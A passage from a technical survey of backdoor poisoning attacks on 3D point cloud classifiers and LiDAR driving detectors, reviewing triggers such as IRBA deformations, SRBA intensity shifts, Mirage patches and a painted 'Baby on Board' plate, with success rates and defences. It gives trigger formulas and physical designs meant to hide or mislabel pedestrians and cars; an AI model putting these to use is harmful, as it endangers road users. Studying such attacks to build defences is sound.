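The gap between roughly 50% and over 95% is partly due to the number of objects available to poison. A dirty-label attacker can poison objects from every class, while PointCBA can poison only those in the target class. On ModelNet10, where bathtubs make up 2.7% of the data and chairs 22.2%, PointCBA succeeded 23.1% of the time with "bathtub" as the target and 64.5% with "chair". The dirty-label attack with a ball trigger succeeded at least 95.8% of the time for every target.

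Poisoning more samples does not raise PointCBA's success rate to that of the dirty-label attacks. With 7% of the training set poisoned, PointCBA reached about 54% on ModelNet10, whereas both dirty-label attacks stayed above 90% at all rates tested. This is probably because PointCBA's training set contains no chair with a ball and the label "table", so the model is never trained to follow the ball when a chair is clearly visible, as the attack requires at test time. The association is also fragile, since moving the ball at random cut the success rate to as little as 19.9%.

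A clean-label attack can do better by reshaping the objects. *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to alter each cloud's fine detail so that a clean classifier would assign it to the target class. A penalty kept the altered cloud close to the original. The attack's success rate averaged 82.4% on ModelNet40 but only 5.6% after outlier removal, because the alterations left isolated points. A version trained to avoid such points reached 17.7% with the filter and 62.8% without it. Because the network is trained to fool a clean classifier, some of this success may be ordinary evasion, which needs no backdoor.

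### IRBA: bending different parts differently

Random rotation defeats a rotation trigger because it reproduces the trigger on correctly labelled objects. IRBA, the attack in *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, instead uses a deformation that ordinary augmentation is unlikely to reproduce. The deformation method comes from *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021), where it was an augmentation technique for giving training objects realistic variety, such as people in different postures or airplanes with longer wings.

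IRBA applies the deformation in four steps:

1. Choose 16 anchor points on the object. The first is random, and each later one is the point farthest from those already chosen.
2. For each anchor aⱼ, make a copy of the whole cloud, enlarged and turned about that anchor. A point x moves to Tⱼ(x) = RS(x − aⱼ) + aⱼ, where R turns by 5° about each of the three axes and S enlarges five times.
3. For each point, give every copy a weight that depends on the distance to its anchor: Kⱼ(x) = exp(−‖x − aⱼ‖² / 2h²), with h = 0.5. Nearby anchors count most.
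4. Move the point to the weighted average of its positions in the 16 copies.

Because IRBA uses the same R and S at every anchor, the result simplifies to

x̂ = x + (RS − I)(x − ā(x))

where ā(x) is the average of the anchors, weighted by their closeness to x. A point that coincides with this local centre stays put, and other points move away from it and turn slightly. The local centre changes gradually across the object, so the surface bends without tearing. A fivefold enlargement sounds drastic, but rescaling the cloud to the unit ball would undo most of the overall growth and leave the bending.

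Kim and colleagues draw a new random transformation at every anchor. IRBA keeps R, S and h fixed, so the poisoned samples share something the model can learn, although the anchors still depend on the object.

#### Tests with outlier removal and rotation

In the experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set. When the trainer did not preprocess the clouds, IRBA had success rates of 90.5% to 99.2% across ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart. In a second set of tests, the trainer applied the 30-neighbour outlier filter described earlier and rotated each object by a random angle of up to 20° about the vertical axis. The table gives the results on ModelNet40, in per cent.

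| Model | Accuracy, untampered model | Accuracy, IRBA | IRBA success | IRBA success, filter and rotation | Ball success, filter and rotation | Rotation success, filter and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.1 | 87.1 | 93.2 | 83.7 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| PointNet++ | 91.5 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 90.2 | 19.7 | 11.4 |
| DGCNN | 92.0 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 85.1 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| PointCNN | 86.9 | 83.9 | 94.6 | 84.2 | 26.3 | 5.0 |

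Outlier removal has little effect on IRBA because a smooth bend creates few isolated points. For PointNet++ on ModelNet10, it lowered the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 97.2%, and adding the small rotation lowered the rate to 96.6%.

Heavier augmentation lowers the attack success rate further. Rotating objects freely about all three axes cut it to 72.4%, and adding random scaling, shifting, deletion and jitter cut it to 47.5%. Clean accuracy was still 90.7%, compared with 93.2% without any of these steps. The full set of augmentations therefore gives useful but partial protection, halving the attack's success for a small loss of accuracy.

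A trainer who suspects IRBA could use the same kind of deformation as augmentation. In tests where the trainer did not know the attacker's settings, the attack still had success rates between 55.4% and 90.9%. Augmentation with this deformation has to cover the angle, the scale, the number of anchors and h, whereas random rotation about one axis has to cover only a single angle.

IRBA reaches its highest success rates only on favourable data. When Ning and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 5%, they found success rates of 69.7% to 94.1% on ModelNet40 and 59.3% to 89.5% on KITTI. Combining outlier removal with six kinds of augmentation reduced the success rate on KITTI to 21.6% for PointNet.

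The bending is easier to notice when viewers can compare the cloud with the clean original. In IRBA's own study, 20 people rated how likely it was that a cloud had been modified, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave IRBA's clouds average scores between 1.4 and 2.4. Feng and colleagues also asked 20 people but showed them the clean original alongside, and the score rose to 4.05. The first study is closer to how someone would check a training set, since they usually wouldn't have the original.

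*iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024) gets a related effect by passing each cloud through a network that compresses and rebuilds it. The rebuilding errors serve as the trigger. In Ning and colleagues' tests on KITTI, this attack succeeded 86.1% of the time on PointNet, but only 3.8% after the full set of preparation steps.

### SPBA: small movements on complicated surfaces

SPBA, an attack by Feng and colleagues, hides its changes where the surface is already irregular. Extra bumps are easier to notice on the smooth side of a vase than among its flowers.

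The attack starts by picking 32 well-spread centres and grouping each with nearby points into a patch of 32. To find irregular patches, it estimates the curvature at each point from the directions to the point's ten nearest neighbours:

C(x) = average of |cos(angle between the surface normal at x and the direction to a neighbour)|

The surface normal is the direction perpendicular to the surface. On a flat plate, the direction from a point to any neighbour is at a right angle to the normal, so C is zero. A point's score is the standard deviation of C among its neighbours, and a patch's score is the average of its points' scores. SPBA alters the 16 patches with the highest scores.

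The same list of movements can't serve as a trigger for every patch, because the points have no fixed order. SPBA gets round this by linking each point in a patch to its ten nearest neighbours and computing the patterns in which the linked points can move together. These patterns range from smooth ones, where neighbours move alike, to jagged ones, where they move in opposite directions. If the columns of a matrix U hold the patterns and S holds the patch's coordinates, the altered patch is

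U(UᵀS + ξ) = S + Uξ

The trigger ξ is a set of 32 × 3 numbers, each the amount of one pattern to add in one direction. It is the same for every patch and object, but U depends on the patch, so the points move differently from patch to patch.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* (2024) had already applied this idea to the whole cloud, which requires a trigger of 1,024 × 3 numbers. Working on patches reduces the computation needed to insert the trigger by 98.4%.

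SPBA assumes a stronger attacker than the attacks above do. The attacker controls training and alternates between updating the model and updating ξ, with a penalty for moving points too far. This fits a dishonest supplier of trained models better than someone who contributes a few examples to a dataset.

With 10% of the training set poisoned, SPBA succeeded between 96.9% and 98.0% of the time on ModelNet40 against PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointNeXt. The poisoned models averaged 89.2% accuracy on clean inputs, compared with 89.7% for models trained without poisoned data. On ShapeNetPart, the attack succeeded at least 98.3% of the time, and average accuracy on clean inputs was 98.4%, compared with 98.8% without poisoning. With only 2.5% of the training set poisoned, the attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time against PointNet++.

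Although the attack works patch by patch, it moves an average of 452 of the 1,024 points, or 44% of the cloud. It can succeed with fewer, since altering a single patch still gave a success rate of 97.4% on PointNet++, though with somewhat more distortion. Choosing the most irregular patches mainly reduced distortion, by about a sixth. The success rate on ModelNet40 averaged 97.6% with these patches and 96.4% with random ones.

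Feng and colleagues tested six kinds of augmentation separately on PointNet++. Jitter lowered the attack's success rate the most, but only to 95.0%. Removing outliers at test time left it at 97.4%. They also tested FLARE, which identifies poisoned training samples by their unusually stable activations inside the model. It found 29.8% of SPBA's samples and 56.9% of those that used a ball as the trigger. But a defender who receives a finished model from the attacker may have no training set to search. Screening inputs with PointCRT, covered in a later section, fits that defender's situation better.

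All of these tests used clean computer models of objects. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that real scans vary more in density and noise, and that they do not yet have a way to produce the trigger on a physical object.

### SRBA: leaving the geometry untouched

Many classifiers take more than point coordinates as input. SRBA, an attack by Ning and colleagues, alters only the additional values, which are reflected intensity in KITTI and surface normals in ModelNet. These values tend to differ between classes, which makes them useful for classification.

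The attacker chooses a well-spread subset of points and adds the same amount s to the extra values of each:

(p, f) becomes (p, G(f + s))

Here p is the point's position and f its extra values. G keeps the result valid, for example by capping intensity at the maximum. The attacker chooses s by Bayesian optimisation, training a surrogate for a few epochs with each candidate and measuring the surrogate's loss on the poisoned samples. A penalty on the size of s favours small shifts. The search is a refinement, because most randomly chosen shifts also worked.

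At a poisoning rate of 5%, SRBA succeeded at least 94.4% of the time on ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and KITTI, across six models, including two transformers. Its success rate on KITTI ranged from 98.4% to 99.5%. Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Shifting the values of only 100 points gave a success rate of around 80% on PointNet.

The attack succeeded less often when each class had its own target, at rates between 38.8% and 90.8%. A single shift then has to produce different wrong labels for objects of different classes, so the model must still recognise the true class.

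#### Defences that look in the wrong place

With outlier removal and six kinds of augmentation, SRBA still had a 99.6% attack success rate against PointNet on KITTI. This is unsurprising, because these steps all move or delete points and don't change the intensity of those that remain. They gave no protection in this case and lowered clean accuracy from 86.5% to 80.4%.

Ning and colleagues also tried three methods of finding the trigger or the poisoned samples. STRIP mixes an input with clean clouds and checks whether the prediction stays unusually constant, but the mixing disrupted SRBA's trigger, so poisoned inputs behaved like clean ones. Spectral Signature, which looks for unusual internal features, also failed to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. A map of the most influential points clearly highlighted a ball-shaped trigger, but for SRBA it showed scattered points, much as it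 does for a clean cloud.

A more targeted defence adds random noise to the extra values during training. Its results are mixed, although Ning and colleagues call it ineffective. The attack succeeded 73.4% to 84.4% of the time when the trigger covered 200 to 800 points, but only 39.3% of the time on ModelNet10 and 32.9% on KITTI when it covered all 1,024. The noise appears to shift these values for all the points in a cloud together, which would reproduce a trigger that does the same, just as random rotation reproduces a rotation trigger. A trigger that shifts only some of the values avoids this.

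A trainer could also discard the intensity values. SRBA can't trigger a model that takes only coordinates as input, but the model loses any accuracy the intensities would have added.

People can't see the trigger in a plot of the points, but on ModelNet the main version of SRBA changed the distribution of the data, measured by Wasserstein distance, more than any of the four attacks it was compared with. A smaller shift reduced this change by about three-quarters, and the attack still succeeded 92.1% of the time on ModelNet40.

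Ning and colleagues edit intensities in stored data. Changing the intensities recorded from a real object would require changing how it reflects laser light, which also depends on distance and angle. Chaturvedi and colleagues model these effects for a material trigger in attacks on driving detectors. Parsons and Li leave optimising intensity to future work.

### The same five points under four triggers

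In this example, five points are spaced along a bar, each with an intensity of 0.2. The table shows their coordinates (x, y, z) followed by the intensity.

| Point | Original | Added cluster | Rotation by 10° | Local deformation | Intensity shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0, 0), 0.2 | unchanged | (−0.985, −0.174, 0), 0.2 | unchanged | (−1, 0, 0), **0.5** |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0, 0), 0.2 | unchanged | (−0.492, −0.087, 0), 0.2 | (−0.407, 0, 0), 0.2 | unchanged |
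| 3 | (0, 0, 0), 0.2 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | (0, 0, 0), **0.5** |
| 4 | (0.5, 0, 0), 0.2 | unchanged | (0.492, 0.087, 0), 0.2 | (0.407, 0, 0), 0.2 | unchanged |
| 5 | (1, 0, 0), 0.2 | unchanged | (0.985, 0.174, 0), 0.2 | unchanged | (1, 0, 0), **0.5** |
| New | none | (0, 0.3, 0), 0.2 and (0.05, 0.3, 0), 0.2 | none | none | none |

The rotation about the vertical axis changes x and y for every point except the one on the axis. It doesn't change z, and the bar stays straight with its points evenly spaced.

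The deformation column shows a simplified IRBA with anchors at the two ends of the bar, an enlargement of 1.2, no rotation and h = 0.5. Enlarging about the left end would move point 2 to −0.4, and enlarging about the right end would move it to −0.8. Point 2 is much closer to the left end, so the left end has a weight of 0.607 and the right end 0.011, which gives a weighted average of −0.407. Point 4 moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, while the ends and the middle do not move, to three decimal places. No single rotation or scaling of the bar could produce this pattern. The full IRBA also rotates the copies, which would change y and z.

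In the last column, the attacker adds 0.3 to the intensities of points 1, 3 and 5 and moves nothing.

### Where each trigger lies

Yang and colleagues group triggers mainly by what they alter, but the location of the alteration matters more for a defence that splits the cloud into parts. A part cut from the far side of an object contains no points from a small ball used as a trigger, whereas a rotation affects every part. Whether the model still responds to the trigger in a single part has to be tested.

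| Trigger | What changes | Where it lies in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted ball, including PointCBA's at test time | New points, sometimes replacing old ones | One small region near the object |
| Pair of balls (*STONE*) | New points replacing old ones | Two small regions, one above the other |
| Rotation | Coordinates of all points off the axis | The whole cloud |
| Local deformation (IRBA) | Coordinates of nearly all points, by different amounts | The whole cloud |
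| Reconstruction errors (iBA) | Coordinates throughout the object | The whole cloud |
| Spectral trigger on the full cloud | Coordinates throughout the object | The whole cloud |
| SPBA, 16 patches | Coordinates of about 44% of points | Many patches, mostly where the surface is irregular |
| SPBA, one patch | Coordinates of 32 points | One small region on the object |
| Intensity or normal shift (SRBA) | Extra values of selected points, no coordinates | Spread across the whole cloud |

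## Backdoors in LiDAR detectors for driving

A driving detector has to find objects itself, unlike the classifiers in Xiang and colleagues' KITTI test. For each object, it returns a 3D box with a position, size, heading, class and confidence score. Attackers can target different parts of this output. In a disappearance attack, the detector misses a car, and the self-driving vehicle may hit it. In a resizing attack, the detector finds the car but draws the box too small, so the vehicle overestimates how much room it has. In a misclassification attack, the detector assigns the wrong class, such as "car" for a pedestrian, which could make the vehicle predict the object's movements incorrectly.

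The label of a training scan is a list of bounding boxes. A dirty-label attacker who wants the detector to miss cars adds the trigger to a car and deletes its box, and one who wants the detector to predict smaller boxes shrinks the box instead. A good trigger is harder to design for detectors than for classifiers because the scanner scans it from changing distances and angles, and fewer points land on it as it gets farther away.

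Detectors organise the points in different ways, which affects how well an attack on one works on another. PointPillars divides the scene into vertical columns, runs a small PointNet on each, and treats the result as a flat image seen from above. VoxelNet and SECOND divide the scene into small cubes and keep more of its vertical structure. 3DSSD works on the points directly.

### Early attacks: roof loads and stickers

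*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presented the first backdoor attack on LiDAR detectors, which hides a car when an ordinary object is placed on its roof. The attacker knows the victim model's architecture and contributes annotated scans, as the owner of a self-driving car might. The attacker uses a surrogate model with the same architecture to find the spot on the roof where the object most changes the surrogate's internal features for the car. The attacker then adds the object to some cars in the training scans and deletes those cars' bounding boxes.

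The main target was PIXOR, a detector that uses a top-down view of the scene. With 14% of the training scans poisoned, a simulated ball of radius 0.4 m hid 92% of cars from the detector. A ball at a random place on the roof hid 74%.

A car without a box is easy to notice in a training scan, so a second version of the attack leaves the real cars unchanged. It adds fake cars and attaches the trigger to those. The fakes are clusters of points that resemble a car in the surrogate's features but don't look like one to a person. When 50 people searched a sample of scans for vehicles, they noticed the fakes in only 13.5% of observations. The attack success rate fell to 75% with this version.

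Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack with real objects, driving a car with a 64-beam scanner towards a Honda sedan from 30 m away to 5 m. The backdoored detector missed the sedan in 96% of 187 scans with a cargo bag about a metre long on the roof, and in 97% of 130 scans with an exercise ball there instead. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time when the sedan was moving, and 76% of the time when a suitcase replaced the bag. They give no figure for an untampered detector with the same roof loads, so some of the misses may have nothing to do with the backdoor, although an ordinary roof load is unlikely to account for most of them.

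They tried one defence, adding correctly labelled cars with objects on their roofs to the training set. A mixture of balls, cylinders and boxes lowered the cargo bag's success rate from 94% to 77%, and boxes alone lowered it to 72%. This is the same idea as using random rotation against a rotation trigger, but roof loads vary in more ways than a single angle does, and the defender has to guess what the attacker will use.

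Li, Wen and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler attack in *BadLiDet*. According to Parsons and Li, it makes small changes to the raw points, does not rely on a particular trigger shape, and works on several detectors.

Zhang and colleagues suggested combining LiDAR with cameras as another defence, but an attacker can then target the camera too. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked detectors that fuse the two sensors, using a trigger that appears only in the camera image. Many fusion detectors use image features only at the pixels where LiDAR points fall. They therefore miss most of a small image trigger, and the part they pick up differs from scan to scan.

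BadFusion avoids this problem by using a patch of one solid colour, so it matters little which of its pixels the detector reads. A separate model predicts from the image alone where on the car LiDAR points are densest, and the attacker places the patch there. With 15% of KITTI's training data poisoned and a patch of 15 × 15 pixels, the resizing attack succeeded 90.5% to 95.3% of the time on three fusion detectors. The patch is meant to represent a sticker, but these tests were digital.

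### Mirage: a patch that the annotators label correctly

In all of these attacks, the attacker supplies or changes the training labels. Mirage, by Parsons and Li, doesn't require this. The attacker only attaches an object to a few cars that data-collection vehicles will pass, and the company's own annotators then box and label those cars correctly. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and has no influence over its training. Later, someone attaches the same object to a pedestrian or cyclist to make the detector report a car.

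PointCBA keeps the correct labels on poisoned objects and compensates by making the objects harder to recognise. Mirage instead optimises the trigger until a detector treats the trigger itself as evidence of a car.

#### Building the patch

The attacker needs a surrogate detector to optimise against. Parsons and Li use 3DSSD because it takes the coordinates directly, so a small movement of a point produces a small, computable change in the output. This relationship is lost when points are sorted into columns or cubes. They train the surrogate on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and then tune it on cars from KITTI. It learns only to separate cars from background, which they expect to give cleaner gradients than a detector with several classes.

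The patch δ starts as 250 random points inside a ball of radius 1 m. The attacker adds it to a scan x that contains a car, runs the surrogate, and moves the points to reduce a loss:

minimise over δ the average of [L_class + L_place + L_density], computed from the surrogate's output on x ∪ δ

L_class pushes the surrogate's confidence that there is a car at the patch towards one. L_place pulls the centre of the predicted box onto the centre of the patch, and L_density favours several candidate boxes close by. The loss has no term for making the box the size of a car. The optimisation makes 24 passes over 600 KITTI scans and changes only the points' coordinates, leaving each point's intensity at a random value between 0.5 and 1.

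Detectors often keep only a limited number of points from each column or cube, which could remove some of the patch's points. The attacker therefore replaces each of the 250 points with four, a few millimetres apart, for 1,000 points in all.

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attacker adds the patch to one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 training scans and leaves the bounding boxes and class labels unchanged. The victim is a PointPillars detector pretrained on KITTI and then fine-tuned on the poisoned set.

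#### What happened to pedestrians and cyclists

To test the attack, Parsons and Li placed the patch at the centre of 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, each in a different scan. They counted a misclassification when the detector no longer found the person and reported a car within 3 m of the patch. They counted a disappearance when it found neither the person nor a car within that distance. For comparison, they repeated the whole attack with an unoptimised ball of random points. The table gives the results in per cent, counting every car reported with a confidence of at least 0.1.

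| Detector | Trigger | Pedestrian becomes car | Cyclist becomes car | Average, becomes car | Average, disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Random ball | 29 | 55 | 42 | 58 |
| PointPillars | Mirage | 63 | 83 | 73 | 26 |
| SECOND | Random ball | 47 | 66 | 56.5 | 27.5 |
| SECOND | Mirage | 45 | 50 | 47.5 | 27 |

PointPillars almost never recognised someone carrying either trigger as a person. Optimising the patch hardly changed this, but raised the share reported as cars from 42% to 73%. Pedestrians were reported as cars less often than cyclists were, which Parsons and Li attribute to the small number of laser points that a pedestrian returns.

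Parsons and Li don't report testing the patch on an unpoisoned PointPillars, so some of the 73% could be ordinary evasion rather than an effect of the backdoor. A thousand extra points in the middle of a pedestrian might well confuse an unpoisoned detector, and the attacker tuned these points until an unpoisoned surrogate detected a car. The random ball doesn't separate the two effects, because the detector in that test had also been trained on poisoned scans.

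The 73% also comes from a favourable setting. Of the 360 combinations of poisoning rate, radius and point density tested on PointPillars, the best reached 83%. With each point copied four times, as in the main test, the median was 33%. Patches with a radius of 0.9 m or less produced few misclassifications at any poisoning rate, though they still made the detector miss many people.

Each result in the main tests comes from a single training run, and results appear to vary between runs. In a separate test of trigger shapes at a poisoning rate of 2%, the ball made the detector label 61% of people as cars, a smaller share than in the main test with a quarter as many poisoned scans. A box with the proportions of a car achieved only 26%, and the cars detected were typically 7.7 m from the patch. The ball probably worked better because it is denser and looks the same from every side.

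#### Transfer to SECOND

The attack on SECOND needed much easier conditions. Parsons and Li raised the poisoning rate to 10%, enlarged the patch to a radius of 1.25 m and 1,500 points, and counted cars up to 5 m away. They also loosened the rule for deciding that the detector no longer detected the original person. Even so, the misclassification rate was 47.5%, lower than the rate for the random ball.

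The order reverses when only detections with a confidence of at least 0.5 count. Mirage then made SECOND report 25.5% of people as cars, compared with 8% for the random ball. Optimisation therefore carries over to SECOND, but mostly by raising the confidence of the false car detections. PointPillars flattens each vertical column of points, so a dense blob fills its cell whatever its vertical shape. SECOND also uses the vertical shape, which for a blob differs from a car's.

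#### Clean performance and defences

The poisoned PointPillars had a mean average precision of 57.5 on ordinary KITTI scans, compared with 63.6 for the original model. This score summarises the precision-recall curves across the three classes. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of the loss to the additional training, because the model poisoned with the random ball lost even more, 7.7 points. But both models were poisoned, and a fair comparison would use a model given the same additional training on clean data. Their explanation is probably still right, because only sixteen scans were altered. A company that tracked this score would still notice the six-point drop.

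They tested no defences but discuss why existing ones might work poorly. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the annotations. Outlier removal could delete some of the patch, but it could also delete the few points that a distant pedestrian returns. A search for unusually bright clusters would flag traffic signs, which reflect just as strongly. CloudFort combines several predictions about one object, and it is unclear how to combine the varying lists of boxes that a detector returns. These concerns are reasonable, but without experiments nobody knows whether a defence such as a filter tuned to dense one-metre blobs would stop the attack.

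#### Could someone build it?

Parsons and Li have not built the patch, and they call a physical demonstration the most immediate next step. They propose mounting small chrome balls on struts no more than 2 mm thick. A black coating on the struts would absorb infrared light so that the scanner detects only the balls. A pedestrian could wear the device as a backpack, or a cyclist could fix it to the rear rack.

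The illustrated device for making a cyclist disappear is about 0.4 m across and has 30 reflectors. The patch that made the detector classify people as cars began as a ball 2 m across, which would be awkward to carry. The simulation also inserts 1,000 points at every distance, whereas a real object returns fewer points as it moves away from the scanner. A physical version of the misclassification attack is therefore much farther off than one of the disappearance attack.

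### MOBA: choosing the material

MOBA takes the opposite approach to Mirage, starting with a cheap object that an attacker can build today but requiring false labels. Chaturvedi and colleagues assume an attacker who poisons a public dataset, alters its bounding boxes and releases it for others to train on.

A LiDAR scanner records an intensity with each point, which depends on the material as well as on distance and angle. Detectors commonly take intensity as an input, so a detector that learned a trigger with the wrong intensities may not respond to the real object.

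#### From paint to numbers

A surface can reflect light like a mirror, in one direction, or diffusely, in all directions. A mirror-like surface looks bright to the scanner only when it faces the beam almost squarely. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore give more weight to diffuse reflection when they score a material:

score = 0.2 × R_mirror + 0.8 × R_diffuse

They calculate both terms for a wavelength of 905 nm, which most automotive scanners use, and average them over angles from 0° to 80°. Titanium dioxide, the pigment in ordinary white paint, averages 0.18 for mirror-like reflection and 0.28 for diffuse, which gives a score of 0.26. Aluminium scores 0.21, copper 0.20 and paper 0.17.

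To simulate the painted surface in training scans, they use the Oren–Nayar model of rough surfaces:

R_diffuse = (ρ/π) · [A + B · max(0, cos Δφ) · sin α · tan β]

Here ρ is the share of light that the material scatters, and A and B depend on its roughness. The angles α and β are the larger and smaller of the angles at which light arrives and leaves, measured from the perpendicular, and Δφ is the difference between the two directions around that perpendicular. An attacker who edits stored scans doesn't know these angles, so the method replaces the terms that contain them with averages. The average of max(0, cos Δφ) is 1/π and the average of the rest is 4/3, which leaves

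R_diffuse ≈ (ρ/π) · (A + 4B/3π)

For titanium dioxide this comes to about 0.26. The first average is questionable for a laser scanner, because the laser and detector sit next to each other and the measured light returns almost along the path it came. Δφ is then close to zero and max(0, cos Δφ) is close to 1, which would raise the result to about 0.37.

The simulation also thins out the trigger with distance. For a flat patch of width w and height h on a car at distance d, the numbers of columns and rows of points are

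columns = max(m, s·w/d), rows = max(m, s·h/d)

where s reflects the scanner's resolution and m is a minimum. Doubling the distance halves both numbers, so a quarter of the points remain until the minimum takes over. Mirage has no such adjustment.

#### A sign in the rear window

The physical trigger is an 8-by-12-inch metal plate, covered in titanium dioxide paint and disguised with stickers as a "Baby on Board" sign. It costs less than $10. The attacker fixes it to the rear window, where the glass returns few points, so the plate stands out to the scanner.

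Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of KITTI's training data with the simulated plate and trained four detectors, one of which, MVX-Net, also uses a camera. They recorded about 500 samples outdoors with their own scanner and camera, with the real plate on a vehicle at various distances and angles. The table gives the resizing attack's percentage success rates on the recorded data, for the full method and for versions that leave out one part of the simulation.

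| Detector | Full MOBA | Without intensity model | Without distance scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 93.9 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| SECOND | 94.0 | 57.1 | 79.6 |
| PointPillars | 90.2 | 53.1 | 85.7 |
| MVX-Net | 95.9 | 81.6 | 79.6 |

Removing the intensity model had the largest effect on SECOND and PointPillars, with a drop of about 37 percentage points. The three LiDAR-only detectors kept a mean average precision of around 90% on clean data. The disappearance attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on VoxelNet but only 58.3% on MVX-Net. MVX-Net's camera may have helped against this attack, but it gave no protection against resizing.

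These figures seem to come from a small number of test cases. Many of the unrounded percentages match whole numbers out of 49, such as 95.91 (47), 93.87 (46) and 79.59 (39). If each test covered 49 samples, one sample changes the result by about two percentage points. It is also unclear what the resizing figures measure, because success is defined as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, but the fractions look more like counts of successful attacks.

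The main claim is that the attack needs a realistic model of the material. In a test on MVX-Net, however, random intensities gave a success rate of 91.83%, compared with 95.91% for the physical model, which would be a difference of two samples out of 49. A fixed intensity of 0.5 did worse, at 79.59%. Random values may train the detector to respond to the plate at any brightness, which would serve an attacker nearly as well as the physical model does. Chaturvedi and colleagues did not try random intensities on SECOND or PointPillars, where the intensity model made the biggest difference.

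Success depended on the material of the real plate. Titanium dioxide succeeded 95.9% of the time, copper 78.4% and aluminium 37.3%, while paper signs of similar appearance reached 46% to 51%. The score correctly ranked titanium dioxide first, but wrongly ranked aluminium second and paper last.

The attack succeeded between 88.9% and 96.4% of the time from the left, the right and straight behind. It succeeded every time at close and long range and 80% of the time at medium range. But it needs a lot of poisoned data. On VoxelNet, lowering the poisoning rate from 15% to 5% reduced the success rate from 93.9% to 70%.

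Chaturvedi and colleagues also report that MOBA far outperforms the two earlier LiDAR attacks, which succeeded between 34% and 50% of the time on the three LiDAR-only detectors. But they rebuilt both attacks to use their own small plate as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues had designed theirs for large objects on a car's roof, and on a different detector its basic version hid the sedan in 96% of scans with the bag and 97% with the ball. The comparison shows that a small trigger needs careful simulation, but it is weak evidence of which attack is more dangerous. The stronger argument for MOBA is that a sign in a window attracts less attention than an exercise ball on a roof.

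As with Mirage, the attack was not tested against any defence designed to stop backdoors. The backdoor did survive the random transformations, point sampling and regularisation used in training.

### Robots and real incidents

Researchers have also planted backdoors in real robots, but the triggers appear in camera images. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered five training demonstrations, a tenth of the total, for two commercial robot arms. When an ordinary workshop object lay in a particular part of the camera's view, the arms dropped what they were carrying in 80% to 100% of runs. The usual safety checks don't stop this movement because it stays within the arm's speed and force limits. A defence restored the sorting task in all five test runs by blanking out suspicious parts of the image away from the objects the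 arm was handling.

*When Attention Betrays* (2026) describes tests on robots that grasp cans and cubes, with a trigger object placed at random in the camera's view. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), Huang, Ye and colleagues used small printed patches to attack a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Yang and colleagues note that research on point cloud backdoors has mainly dealt with recognition. None of these robot experiments put a trigger in a point cloud, and none of the driving or robot studies reports a backdoor attack outside an experiment.

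## Recovering the trigger from a trained classifier

A company that buys a trained classifier usually has no training set to search for poisoned samples, but it can examine the model before using it. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) proposed the first way to do this for point clouds in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks against Point Cloud Classifiers*, a few months after publishing the ball attack. They assume the defender has the model and a few clean clouds from each class, but has no training data and cannot train a second classifier for comparison.

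Xiang and colleagues use a reverse-engineering defence, a type first developed for images. The defender searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give many different inputs the same wrong label. Such a change usually has to be large in a clean model, but a backdoor trigger is a small change that has this effect, so finding an unusually small one is evidence of a backdoor. For images, the defender searches for a faint pattern or a small patch of pixels, whereas Xiang and colleagues search for an inserted point.

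### Searching with a single point

In Xiang and colleagues' attack, the ball's location affected the success rate much more than its shape did. The detector therefore ignores shape and adds one point at a time, which leaves only three coordinates to find. For a source class s and a target class t, the ideal search would be

minimise over c the sum of d(c, X) over the clean clouds X of class s

subject to: f(X ∪ {c}) = t for at least 90% of these clouds

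As in the attack, d(c, X) is the distance from c to the nearest point of X. For most pairs of classes, a point that meets the condition has to lie far from the objects, but for the pair the attacker chose, one should lie close to them, probably near where the attacker put the ball.

This search is hard because a label either changes or stays the same, so the 90% condition gives gradient descent no slope to follow. For many pairs of classes, there may also be no reasonably close location at which one point turns 90% of the source clouds into the target class. Xiang and colleagues therefore accept any wrong label at first and identify the target class afterwards. This also reduces the number of group searches for the 40 classes of ModelNet40 from 1,560, one for each ordered pair, to 40.

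For each source class s, the detector adapts the search that the attacker uses to place the ball. It runs the search on the victim model instead of a surrogate, and it needs the labels to change, whereas the attacker needs only a slight rise in the target class's probability. The steps are:

1. Starting from a random location c, move c in small steps to reduce the loss

 sum over X of [h(s | X ∪ {c}) − max over k ≠ s of h(k | X ∪ {c})] + λ · sum over X of d(c, X)

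 where h is the model's score for a class before it converts the scores to probabilities. The bracket is the lead of the correct class over the strongest wrong one, and it becomes negative when the label changes.
2. Adjust λ as the attacker does, except that the condition is now that the model misclassifies at least 90% of the clouds. Keep the closest location that meets it.
3. Add a point at this location to every clean cloud of class s and note the wrong labels. The most common one is the suspected target class.
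4. Repeat the search for each cloud separately, now looking for the closest point that gives that one cloud the suspected target label.

With ten clouds per class, step 4 adds 400 searches. Each runs on one cloud instead of ten, so together they take about as much computation as the 40 group searches.

### Intrinsic backdoors

For some pairs of classes, adding one point close to most of the source objects can make even a clean model assign most of them to the same wrong class. Xiang and colleagues call this an intrinsic backdoor and suggest that it arises when the two classes resemble each other. A detector that relied on distance alone would falsely report an attack on such a model.

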